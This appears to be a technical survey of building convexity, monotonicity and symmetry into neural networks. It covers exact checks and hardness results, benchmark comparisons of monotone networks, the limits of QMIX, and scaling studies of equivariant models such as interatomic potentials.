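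If the multiple is positive, the total's slope in x₁ drops as x₁ passes zero, which is impossible because every total in an ICNN is convex. If the multiple is negative, the neuron is active near the origin and has a kink there along x₁ = 0. Since f is zero near the origin, something would have to cancel that kink, but the other second-layer neuron is inactive there and a direct connection has no kinks.

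A deeper ICNN can compute the function. The function is the maximum of six linear functions of x₁ and x₂, so the construction in the section on ICNNs needs five hidden layers of one neuron each.

### Adding up the active paths

The general condition for convexity constrains a sum over paths instead of the sign of each weight. At a point where only one hidden neuron switches, the sum is taken over every path from that neuron to the output along which all later neurons are active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Crossing the switching surface changes the network's slopes by a multiple of this sum, so in a convex network the sum can't be negative.

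For h₁ in the example, one path has the product −1 and the other has the product 2. The neuron switches at x₁ = 0, where the active paths depend on x₂:

| x₂, with x₁ = 0 | Path through p | Path through q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Inactive | Active | 2 |
| Above 1 | Active | Active | −1 + 2 = 1 |

The sum would be −1 if only the path through p were active, but this never happens. Both paths from h₂ have the product 1, and both output weights are 1, so the other neurons also meet the condition.

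Gagneux and colleagues prove that every convex ReLU network meets this condition, however many layers it has and however its direct connections are arranged. Conversely, a network that meets the condition is guaranteed to be convex if every hidden neuron switches alone somewhere and every surface where the slope changes comes from a single neuron. They expect a slightly modified version of this assumption to hold for almost every ReLU network, but don't prove it.

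Monotonicity has a similar exact condition, which follows from the chain-rule formula in the section on monotone networks. Wherever the network is linear, the products of the active paths from each input must have a non-negative sum. In the example, the slope in x₁ is 0, 2 or 1, because the path with product −1 is active only when the path with product 2 is also active. The network still fails the path-sign test, which requires each path's product to be non-negative.

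These conditions depend on the biases, which the sign rules do not constrain. Suppose the bias in p changes from −1 to 0. With x₂ = 0.25, the outputs at x₁ = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The function is no longer monotone because it falls between 0 and 0.1. It is no longer convex because its value at the midpoint is above the average of the other two. The example network has both properties at its current parameter values, but training could change the bias in this way and remove them.

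### An exact check for small networks

Checking the convexity condition directly would mean listing paths, whose number grows exponentially with depth. Gagneux and colleagues avoid this with one pass through the part of the network after the neuron being checked. They set that neuron's value to 1, remove all later biases, and leave each later neuron's total unchanged if the neuron is active or replace it with 0 if it isn't. The output is then the sum over active paths.

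Finding every combination of active neurons that can occur is harder. The check does this with an algorithm by Berzins that traces the edges of the regions where the network is linear. The algorithm takes a few seconds for networks with up to ten layers and hundreds of neurons per layer, which can have millions of regions. It works within a bounded box, so the check proves convexity only inside that box.

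Gagneux and colleagues tested the full check on much smaller networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven neurons. For each shape, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights and biases. With two neurons per layer, a random network has a 1 in 64 chance of satisfying the ICNN sign rule, but about four times as many networks were convex. Each additional neuron more than doubled this ratio. Some convex networks that break the rule may compute the same functions as an ICNN of the same shape, so the ratio doesn't measure how many functions the rule excludes.

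The number of regions limits this approach. According to Froese and colleagues, the number of regions can grow in proportion to n^(Ld) for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons. Ignoring constant factors, two hidden layers of 100 neurons give a bound of 10⁸ regions for two inputs and 10¹⁶ for four.

### Symmetric functions from asymmetric layers

The opening section described Bökman and Kahl's network with one hidden neuron that receives only x₁ and has output weight 0. The network computes a symmetric function, although its hidden layer isn't equivariant. Setting the neuron's input weight to 0 as well makes every layer equivariant without changing the function. A less trivial case is max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|), which a network can compute with three neurons but needs six if every layer must be equivariant.

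For some networks, no rewriting is necessary. Suppose f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is ReLU and both weight matrices are square and invertible. If the group acts through A_g on the input and B_g on the output, equivariance means

W₂σ(W₁A_g x) = B_g W₂σ(W₁x).

Writing h for W₁x and multiplying by the inverse of W₂ gives

σ(W₁A_gW₁⁻¹h) = W₂⁻¹B_gW₂σ(h).

The equation holds for every vector h because W₁ is invertible. With ReLU, this is possible only if the matrices on the two sides are the same permutation with positive rescaling. That matrix describes how g acts on the hidden layer, so every layer is equivariant. The converse also holds, so we can decide whether such a network is equivariant by computing the two matrices for each g. However, the theorem requires equal numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, which few practical networks have.

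A trained network can also appear symmetric because of its data. Bökman and Kahl give the example of images in which an important feature always occurs in several orientations. A network that detects only one orientation would be invariant on these images, and with few neurons it could be more accurate than one with equivariant layers. But this invariance would not hold for an image with the feature in only one orientation.

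Bökman and Kahl suspected that convolutional networks trained on images and their mirror images end up with nearly equivariant layers. Flipping all of a network's initial filters and training it on flipped images would produce a mirror image of the original trained network, and training is equally likely to produce either one. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured that reordering the channels is usually enough to bring two trained networks close together. If so, reordering should also bring a network close to its own mirror image, and each filter would then be nearly symmetric or nearly the mirror image of another filter.

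To test this, they flipped every filter in a trained network, reordered the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every layer is exactly equivariant, the reordered copy equals the original and averaging changes nothing. Otherwise, this merging typically reduces accuracy. They trained about 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The following table gives the change under flipping relative to the size of the network's output, and the loss from merging relative to the original accuracy.

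| Training | Accuracy | Change in output when an image is flipped | Accuracy lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 41% | 5.0% |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 28% | 4.0% |
| Flipped images and a penalty for changing the output | 89.2% | 6.3% | 0.19% |
| Equivariant layers by design | 89.9% | 0.0001% | 0.09% |

The penalty made the whole function nearly invariant, and the layers became nearly equivariant too. Even the network designed to be equivariant lost a little accuracy, because the matching method sometimes paired the wrong channels.

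The results were similar for ResNet-50, a larger image network, on ImageNet. With one standard training recipe, the penalty cut the merging loss from 3.8% to 0.5%. Without the penalty, networks merged with their own mirror images lost 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the recipe, compared with about 20 for merging two separately trained networks. Networks trained with four methods that learn from unlabelled images lost between 8% and 17%, although their training also included flipped images.

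None of the conventional networks has a guarantee, since even with the penalty the output still changes by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet when an image is flipped. Merging may provide a way to add one. If the reordering only swaps channels in pairs, the averaged filters satisfy the tying rule for flips exactly, and the guarantee then loses roughly as much accuracy as merging does. Operations that treat the left and right edges of an image differently would still need fixing. Bökman and Kahl tested only horizontal flips, a group with two members.

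### The price of checking

Two inputs can be enough to show that a network isn't monotone, if the larger input gives the smaller output. Problems for which a short proof can confirm every "no" form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are *coNP-complete*. A fast method for any coNP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such a problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

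Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete. The proof in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* translates a logical formula into a network g whose output is always between 0 and 1. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, g is zero everywhere. Otherwise, g(z) = 1 for some input z. The proof then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and asks whether the network

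max(0, g(z) − t)

is non-decreasing in t. If g is always zero, so is the output, and the answer is yes. If g(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the answer is no. A fast monotonicity checker would therefore decide whether any such formula has a solution, a famously hard problem.

The same paper proves a similar result for a simple symmetry. Suppose one of a classifier's inputs is a protected attribute, and a transformation swaps its possible values. Deciding whether the predicted class stays the same under this swap for every input is also coNP-complete.

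Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network is convex becomes hard at two hidden layers. They start with a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. From the graph they build a network with k inputs that outputs zero everywhere if no such nodes exist. If they do exist, the output reaches 1 at some point but never exceeds it. A convex function on the whole space must grow without limit in some direction unless it is constant, so the network is convex only if the nodes don't exist. When they do exist, the output is also zero outside a large enough box, so the network isn't monotone either.

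The proof also shows that the exponent in any general method's running time grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve. For networks of fixed depth, going through all the linear regions is therefore close to the best possible general method.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. But unless P = NP, no test can be fast for every network, as the sign rule is, and also recognise every monotone or convex one.

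### Certification after training

One response to this hardness is to train a network so that a checker can certify it. Liu and colleagues' 2020 method, described in the section on monotone networks, trains with a penalty and checks the result with a mixed-integer search. It checks a deep network in pairs of layers and requires each pair to be monotone by itself, so it can reject a monotone network whose negative effects cancel across pairs.

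Counterexample-guided training instead looks for violations during training and repairs them. Repairing one violation doesn't prove that there are no others, so a guarantee for the trained network still needs a complete search that finds none. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* points out that an existing program for certifying robustness can also check monotonicity if it receives two copies of the network and a rule that one copy's input is at least as large as the other's.

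Gagneux and colleagues suggest using their path condition for convexity as a training penalty. This could produce convex networks that the ICNN sign rule excludes, and the exact check could then certify the small ones.

Building in the pattern can also make other properties easier to check, such as the largest amount by which the output can change when the inputs change by a total of one unit. For general ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even approximating this number to within a constant factor is NP-hard, but Froese and colleagues show how to compute it in polynomial time for ICNNs. A convex function is steepest far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter. The answer is therefore the largest output of the network with all its biases removed, evaluated at the points where one input is 1 or −1 and the others are zero. For the function f above, which is convex despite its negative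 weight, the four outputs are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the answer is 2.

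## Controlled experiments on small and medium tasks

The theorems on size and depth concern the hardest functions of each kind. Measuring how much a constraint reduces performance on an ordinary task requires training constrained and unconstrained models of similar size on the same data. The usual benchmark for monotone networks includes no unconstrained network, so it can only compare monotone designs with each other.

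### Benchmarks for monotone networks

In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor and colleagues compared their network, in which the sign of each weight determines its activation, with eight other monotone methods. They used five datasets in which the output must be monotone in only some of the inputs: 4 of 13 for the COMPAS criminal records, 5 of 28 for loan defaults, 2 of 13 for heart disease, 3 of 7 for the fuel economy of cars, and 8 of 280 for the number of comments on a blog post.

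*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests a different design on the same datasets. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and each neuron adds up the outputs of its curves. The monotone version builds every curve from a sequence of coefficients. Each coefficient is the previous one plus the exponential of a trained number, so the sequence always increases. The network then multiplies the curves by positive weights.

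The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and prediction error for the other two. The last row comes from Krasnov and colleagues and the others from Sartor and colleagues.

| Monotone method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Blog comments (error) | Fuel economy (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | 0.176 | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
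| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Non-negative weights, three activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Limited steepness | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Activations chosen by weight signs | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Monotone KAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

On COMPAS and loan defaults, no method beats the plain sigmoid network by more than 0.3 percentage points. The newer designs help more on heart disease and fuel economy. Krasnov and colleagues left Sartor's network out of their comparison, and their fuel-economy error varied by 4.2 between runs, so the last two rows are not directly comparable.

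Krasnov and colleagues compared their monotone KAN with an ordinary one. The two have almost the same number of parameters, but the monotone one uses ReLU and the ordinary one uses SiLU, a similar activation that isn't monotone. They trained both on random polynomials with positive coefficients, scaled to take values between 0 and 1. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone KAN and about 16,000 for the ordinary one. Predicting 1/2 everywhere would have given an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary KAN failed completely. The monotone KAN was usable on this task, but we can learn little about the usual gain from a comparison with such a poor baseline.

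### Twice as many features for a monotone encoder

An encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use to group or classify inputs. Krasnov and colleagues prove that requiring an encoder to be monotone at most doubles the number of features needed to separate the groups in a finite dataset. If a smooth encoder with N features places the groups inside separate balls, a monotone encoder with at most 2N features can place them inside separate ellipsoids. Only the features that are not already monotone need a second number.

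The proof writes each non-monotone feature as the difference between two increasing ones. For x between −1 and 1, for example,

x² = (x² + 2x) − 2x,

and both x² + 2x and 2x increase with x. The feature x² puts −1 and 1 together and separates them from 0. One monotone feature can't do this, because its value at 0 lies between the other two. The pair (x² + 2x, 2x) sends −1, 0 and 1 to (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (3, 2), and a thin ellipse can contain the first and last points without the middle one.

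The ellipse has to be thin because, by ordinary distance, (−1, −2) is closer to (0, 0) than to (3, 2). Adding more monotone features would not help, because moving from −1 to 0 to 1 never lowers any feature, so 1 can never be closer to −1 than 0 is. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier based on ordinary distance will work as well.

Krasnov and colleagues nevertheless tested with such a classifier, assigning each example the most common label among its ten nearest neighbours. They trained encoders with 2 to 32 features on two sets of small images and two tables of measurements. On handwritten digits and on dried beans, an ordinary KAN was more accurate than a monotone KAN with the same number of features, but less accurate than one with twice as many. On telescope data, the monotone KAN was more accurate even with the same number of features. Doubling the features was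 enough in these cases, though Krasnov and colleagues point out that their theorem only guarantees that a suitable encoder exists, not that training will find it.

They also tested the models on data that was monotone by design. Each image showed a bright spot, and increasing its width, height or brightness never darkened a pixel. The rank correlation between the sum of the learned features and the sum of the true width, height and brightness was 0.83 for the monotone KAN and 0.49 for the ordinary KAN. But the monotone KAN reconstructed the images less accurately, with an error of 12.1 compared with 5.8 for the ordinary KAN.

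### When every competitor is monotone

Lenders often summarise a customer's history with hand-made figures, such as the average balance over the last six months, and feed them to decision trees with monotone constraints. If every summary rises with every past value, the whole system is monotone. Yew Lee Tan therefore argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that comparing a monotone network with an unconstrained one doesn't help such a lender, who already has the guarantee. Tan instead required every model in the comparison to be monotone and measured how much learning the summaries adds over making them by hand.

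Tan's model keeps two numbers as it reads the values xₜ:

eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

The first is a running total in which old values fade, and the second is the highest value so far. The functions g₁ and g₂ and the fading rate α are learned. The score is a monotone function of the final e and m.

All the data were synthetic. Tan measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen risky case above a randomly chosen safe one. When risk depended mainly on recent values, the learned model beat trees given either of two sets of hand-made summaries, by 0.003 and 0.004. Its largest lead was 0.019, when old values faded much faster than one of the sets allowed for. Trees given both sets came within 0.004 of the learned model at every fading rate.

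Tan then tried rules that neither the running total nor the maximum captures well:

| What determines the risk | Learned model | Trees, hand-made summaries | Trees, raw values | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of high values | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Early values only | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Lowest value | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.784 |

The trees that read all 24 raw values are also monotone, so monotonicity itself isn't the obstacle here. Adding the one missing summary to Tan's model brought it to within 0.001 of the best possible score on each rule. But the trees with raw values needed more data. With only 1,000 training sequences, they scored 0.018 below the learned model on a rule that combined recent values with the maximum.

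Tan also made the conventional comparison, against two unconstrained recurrent networks. On five rules, the learned model's AUC ranged from 0.0004 below to 0.0023 above that of the better network. The test favoured the learned model, because the rules used the same two summaries as the model. A generic monotone recurrent network's AUC was 0.007 to 0.021 below that of the better unconstrained network, so monotonicity lowered AUC when the architecture didn't match the task.

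The unconstrained networks violated monotonicity in about 40% of the tests, some of which were designed to find violations. Training with a penalty reduced this only to about 35%, at the one penalty strength Tan used.

### Why constrained weights are hard to train

Non-negative weights remove the cancellation that standard initialisation relies on (see the section on monotone networks). A common default draws the n weights entering a neuron uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. If all n inputs are 1, the neuron's total is typically about 0.6 in size, however large n is. Replacing the weights with their absolute values gives an average total of √n/2. This is 5.7 for 128 inputs and 16 for 1,024, so the problem gets worse as layers get wider.

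In a ReLU network with 128 neurons per layer, a signal of 1 grows to about 1,000 after four layers. Sigmoid outputs cannot grow like this, but sigmoids saturate, which means they reach the flat part of their curve and pass on almost no gradient. If the first layer's outputs are all 0.5, the inputs to the second layer's sigmoids are about 2.8, where the slope is 0.05 instead of its maximum of 0.25. In the third layer the inputs are about 5.3, and the slope is 0.005. This growth and saturation explain the exploding and vanishing gradients that Sartor and colleagues measured. When they capped ReLU at 6, all the gradients were exactly zero.

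Non-negative weights also make neurons redundant. When 128 inputs all equal 1, the weighted sums of different neurons differ by only about 5%, because they all add up the same inputs with positive weights. The same calculation applies to the hidden weights of an input-convex neural network (ICNN). In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) analysed how signals spread through layers with non-negative weights and used the results to derive a suitable initialisation. It sped up training and allowed ICNNs to learn without direct connections from the input. Krasnov and colleagues use the same method for part of their monotone KAN.

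Constrained networks may also need longer training. In Tan's main comparison, the monotone model was still training at the limit of 100 passes through the data in 23 of 25 runs, whereas the unconstrained recurrent networks stopped improving after 28 to 96 passes. When Tan raised the limit, one of the conclusions about small datasets reversed.

In *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (2021), Korotin and colleagues used gradients of ICNNs to build pairs of distributions whose true optimal transport map is known. Requiring convexity therefore didn't rule out any of the correct maps, yet many existing methods, with and without ICNNs, did not recover the map faithfully. More accurate maps also didn't always give better results in image generation, so good results on a practical task don't prove that an ICNN has learned the right map.

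### A payoff table that QMIX cannot represent

Sometimes the constraint is wrong for the task. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains teams of agents that share a reward. Each agent has a network that scores its actions, and a mixing network with non-negative weights combines the scores of the chosen actions into a prediction of the team's payoff. Since the prediction never falls when a score rises, the agents can maximise it without communicating if each chooses its highest-scoring action.

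Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C and receive these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −10 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 1 scores A at least as high as B, every prediction in the first row must be at least as high as the one below it, but the payoffs in the second column are −10 and 0. If agent 1 scores B higher, the inequality reverses, and the first column violates it with payoffs of 5 and −10. So no choice of scores and non-negative weights can reproduce the table.

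The best approximation can lead to the wrong decision. If all nine entries count equally, the monotone fit with the smallest squared error predicts −7 throughout the first row and column and 0 elsewhere, with a total error of 12² + 4 × 3² = 180. The best monotone fit that ranks A highest for both agents predicts 5 for the top-left entry and −5 for all the others, with a total error of 200. Minimizing the error therefore teaches the agents to avoid A and miss the payoff of 5.

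*Weighted QMIX* (2020), by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the monotone mixing network but gives some joint actions more weight in training. In this example, counting the top-left entry twice is enough to make both agents choose A, because the error of the first fit, after adjustment to the new weights, rises to 300, while that of the second stays at 200. Other methods change the architecture. QTRAN (2019) learns an unrestricted team value and uses extra training terms to make the agents' individual choices agree with it. QPLEX (2020) lets the positive weights depend on the joint action, so it can represent tables like this one.

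### How much data a correct symmetry saves

Theory suggests that building in a symmetry group with |G| members can reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of about |G|. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this with points in a ring-shaped region. A point at angle θ is labeled 1 if cos(nθ) is positive and 0 otherwise, so the labels do not change under rotations by 360°/n. Each model used the same 1,185-parameter network, and the equivariant one averaged its output over the n rotations.

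Adly counted how many examples a model needed to reach 80% accuracy in at least three of five runs. With 12 lobes, the equivariant model needed 400 and the unconstrained one 6,400. This ratio of 16 is close to the predicted 12, given that Adly doubled the sample size at each step. But in a replication, the equivariant model needed 1,600.

In theory, doubling the group size should double the ratio, which corresponds to a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05. The interval widened to −0.63 to 1.72 when Adly also accounted for variation between training runs. A repeat with more closely spaced sample sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval of −4.82 to 1.71. The results are therefore compatible with the theory but don't establish how fast the ratio grows with group size.

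As a control, Adly averaged another model over the same number of rotations but at 0.7 times the correct angle. With 12 lobes, this shrinks any 12-lobed pattern in the network's output to about a tenth of its strength, so the network must produce a much stronger pattern to compensate. The model with the wrong rotations had a slope of −0.77. Adly concludes that a wrong symmetry is worse than none, but the interval of −1.93 to 1.48 includes zero. There is stronger evidence that the wrong rotations are worse than the right ones, since the slopes differ by 1.97, with an interval of 0.79 to 3.26.

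Enforcing the wrong symmetry exactly can make a task impossible. With three lobes, opposite points on the ring have opposite labels, except on the boundaries between lobes. A network invariant to half-turns gives both points the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time, however much data it is trained on.

Adly also compared built-in symmetry with augmentation. One model averaged its outputs over all the rotations during training but not during testing. In the main experiment, it never reached 80% accuracy with three or more lobes. When it averaged during testing as well, it matched the equivariant model exactly, because the two then perform the same computation. The failure is weak evidence about how well ordinary augmentation works, because Adly's version trained only the average, while ordinary augmentation trains the network to give the right answer for each rotated copy separately.

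Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, studied networks that predict how a scene will change after a robot's action. Equivariance improved predictions when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared with more data. The equivariant models also varied widely between training runs. When Wang used ten of them to plan actions, three failed at every planning distance. Training on up to 1,000 episodes did not remove the variation.

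Depending on the scene, equivariance also made it easier to estimate reliably how many steps ahead a model's predictions could be trusted. Wang calibrated this estimate for each model on scenes facing one direction and tested it on scenes facing others. In a circular two-dimensional arena, ordinary networks did as well as equivariant ones because the scene had already made them nearly symmetric. In a three-dimensional task, Wang tested only rotations about the vertical axis, since gravity breaks the other symmetries. The estimates were never too high for any of the three equivariant models. Of the three ordinary models, one had estimates that were too high in 40% of the checks, one had estimates too cautious to be as useful, and one failed to train properly.

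### False minima and loosened constraints

Equivariance can also make training harder. Xie and Smidt (*A Tale of Two Symmetries*, 2025) show this with the layer for three interchangeable inputs, whose rows of weights are (a, b, b), (b, a, b) and (b, b, a). They trained a student network to imitate a teacher with the same architecture, so a perfect solution existed. They fixed all the other weights at the teacher's values and varied only a and b.

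When a = b, the three hidden neurons are identical. Identical neurons receive identical updates, so with suitably scaled parameters, gradient descent in very small steps can't cross the line a = b. If the teacher has a > b and the student starts with a < b, the student can't reach the solution. Other scalings change the shape of this barrier but don't remove it.

An unconstrained network has similar barriers, but they are harmless because both sides contain equally good solutions. Swapping two neurons moves the network to the other side without changing its function. In the equivariant layer, swapping two rows breaks the required pattern, so one side can be worse than the other.

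Xie and Smidt prove that a second minimum exists if the first minimum isn't on the barrier and the barrier has one fewer dimension than the constrained parameter space. They also assume that the loss rises far from the origin in every direction and has non-zero curvature in every direction wherever its slope is zero. The second minimum can be as good as the first, but in their experiments it was often a false minimum where the student stopped with a large error.

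They then removed the constraint and continued training from the false minimum. The student escaped, temporarily losing its symmetry while its error continued to fall, and reached a perfect fit. Its final weights were the teacher's rows in a different order. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect their sum, so the function was symmetric again. The hidden layer was also symmetric, but its neurons now corresponded to the inputs in a different order. Xie and Smidt report that removing the constraint helps only sometimes, and they don't know exactly when.

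A gentler method, which Xie and Smidt attribute to Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2024), adds an unconstrained part to each equivariant layer, penalises departures from symmetry during training, and removes the extra part at the end. It improved several kinds of equivariant model, though Xie and Smidt describe the gains as often small. The final layers satisfy the equivariance constraint exactly, so the finished network is guaranteed to be equivariant on every input even though it broke the symmetry during training.

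## Scaling studies of built-in symmetry

Building a correct symmetry into a model can reduce the number of training examples it needs on a small task. Many researchers expect this advantage to disappear at scale, because a large model with enough data can learn the symmetry. They often cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

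### AlphaFold 3 drops equivariance

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, ended with an equivariant structure module that gave each amino acid a position and an orientation in space. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced it with a diffusion module. This module is trained to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise has shifted them, and it predicts a new structure by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It works on raw atom coordinates without equivariant processing, and training relies on augmentation instead.

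Abramson and colleagues had noticed that removing most of the old module's complexity made AlphaFold 2 only slightly less accurate. The old module also described molecules in terms specific to amino acids, which was awkward for a model that also had to handle DNA, drugs and ions. AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes more accurately than its predecessor, and Abramson and colleagues concluded that the architecture doesn't need to be equivariant.

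AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can be very accurate without equivariance, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The redesign that removed equivariance also replaced the main processing block, greatly reduced the processing of related protein sequences, introduced diffusion training, and added structures predicted by an older model to the training data. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an equivariant diffusion module would have helped or hurt.

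### A constant advantage at equal compute

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues compared two transformers on a physics task in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024). They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Each model had to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. The task is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole scene, including the direction of gravity.

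One model was a standard transformer. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, and whose hidden features can represent points, directions and rotations. Both models ignored the order of their inputs and moved each object as a rigid body, so they differed mainly in how they handled those three transformations.

Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and for each budget Brehmer and colleagues tried several model sizes. With C for the number of operations, the lowest achievable errors followed these curves:

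standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model had about half the error of the standard one throughout the tested range. The standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error, according to the first formula. The exponents are equal within their uncertainty, so the study gives no clear evidence that the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

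In a second experiment, they fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the standard transformer performed much worse than the equivariant model. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes through the data, each with newly transformed copies. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, but the equivariant model was still more accurate. A shortage of data therefore can't fully explain its advantage at equal compute.

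But operation counts can be misleading. Two models with the same count sometimes differed by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant implementation used the hardware particularly inefficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold saving. The largest compute budget was also only about a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time.

### Exponents that depend on the architecture

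Most of the other evidence comes from *interatomic potentials*, functions that take the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and return their energy. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to that atom's position, so a potential lets chemists simulate how atoms move. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces but are slow. A neural network trained on their results can replace them using a small fraction of the computing time. The energy is invariant to rotations, and the forces are equivariant.

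Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of message-passing network on 34 million molecular samples, using each sample once:

- An unconstrained network computes each message from the raw displacement between two atoms.
- EGNN has hidden vectors that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, which rotations don't change.
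- eSEN uses the spherical-harmonic features described in the section on shared weights, up to degree 4.

All four respect shifts and reorderings of the atoms, but only the last three respect rotations. For each kind, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained models of many sizes and fitted the lowest error at each compute budget C to a constant times C^−γ. A larger γ means the error falls faster as compute grows. The third column of the table is calculated from γ.

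| Network | Exponent γ | Extra compute needed to halve the error | Parameters in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 132 times | 79 million |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 55 times | 63 million |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 15 times | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 3.7 million |

Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant advantage for equivariant networks, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found one that grows with compute. On their fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. They also measured training time in GPU-hours on identical hardware, and the more elaborate equivariant networks again improved faster, even though their operations are slower.

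The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN persisted on a more varied set of four million samples, including metal complexes and biomolecules. It also kept growing when both trained for 100 passes on 1% of the original data. In that test the unconstrained network overfitted without augmentation, and augmentation only brought its exponent back to 0.14. Averaging its predictions over up to 32 rotations reduced the error slightly but left the exponent for model size unchanged.

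Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the unconstrained network with a symmetry penalty, which measured the error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used data slightly more efficiently, but its compute exponent didn't change. Each training step needed six times as many operations, so the fitted exponent implies nearly 30% higher error at equal compute. This penalty compares predictions with correctly rotated answers, so it is a form of augmentation. A different penalty might work better.

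### How much of the gain is due to symmetry?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that scaling improves with the degree of equivariance. "Degree" refers to how detailed the geometric features are, not how exactly the network is equivariant to rotations. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant by design, yet their scaling exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The unconstrained network's exponent is only 0.031 below EGNN's. Raising the maximum degree of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also increased its exponent, although both versions are equivariant to the same rotations.

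Much of the improvement may therefore come from a richer description of the geometry. The networks also differ in input range and depth. GemNet-OC received information about atoms up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The unconstrained network had only five layers because extra depth made it worse in preliminary tests, while EGNN and eSEN had twelve.

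The study was also small by current standards. Every model had to fit in one GPU's 40 GB of memory, so the largest eSEN had only 3.7 million parameters. The comparison doesn't include a plain transformer that received raw coordinates, because it soon stopped improving. It also omits denoising pretraining, in which a model first learns to remove noise from atom positions. Orb, an unconstrained potential, relies on it.

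### Unconstrained potentials with hundreds of millions of parameters

Interatomic potentials called "unconstrained" still have some built-in symmetries. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of an atom's surroundings a network would need to learn each symmetry. They estimate about 20,000 copies for rotations, which is feasible with a large dataset, and 30!, or about 10³², for reorderings of 30 neighbours. Almost all modern potentials therefore build in symmetry under reordering, and usually under shifts too, so researchers disagree mainly about whether to build in symmetry under rotation.

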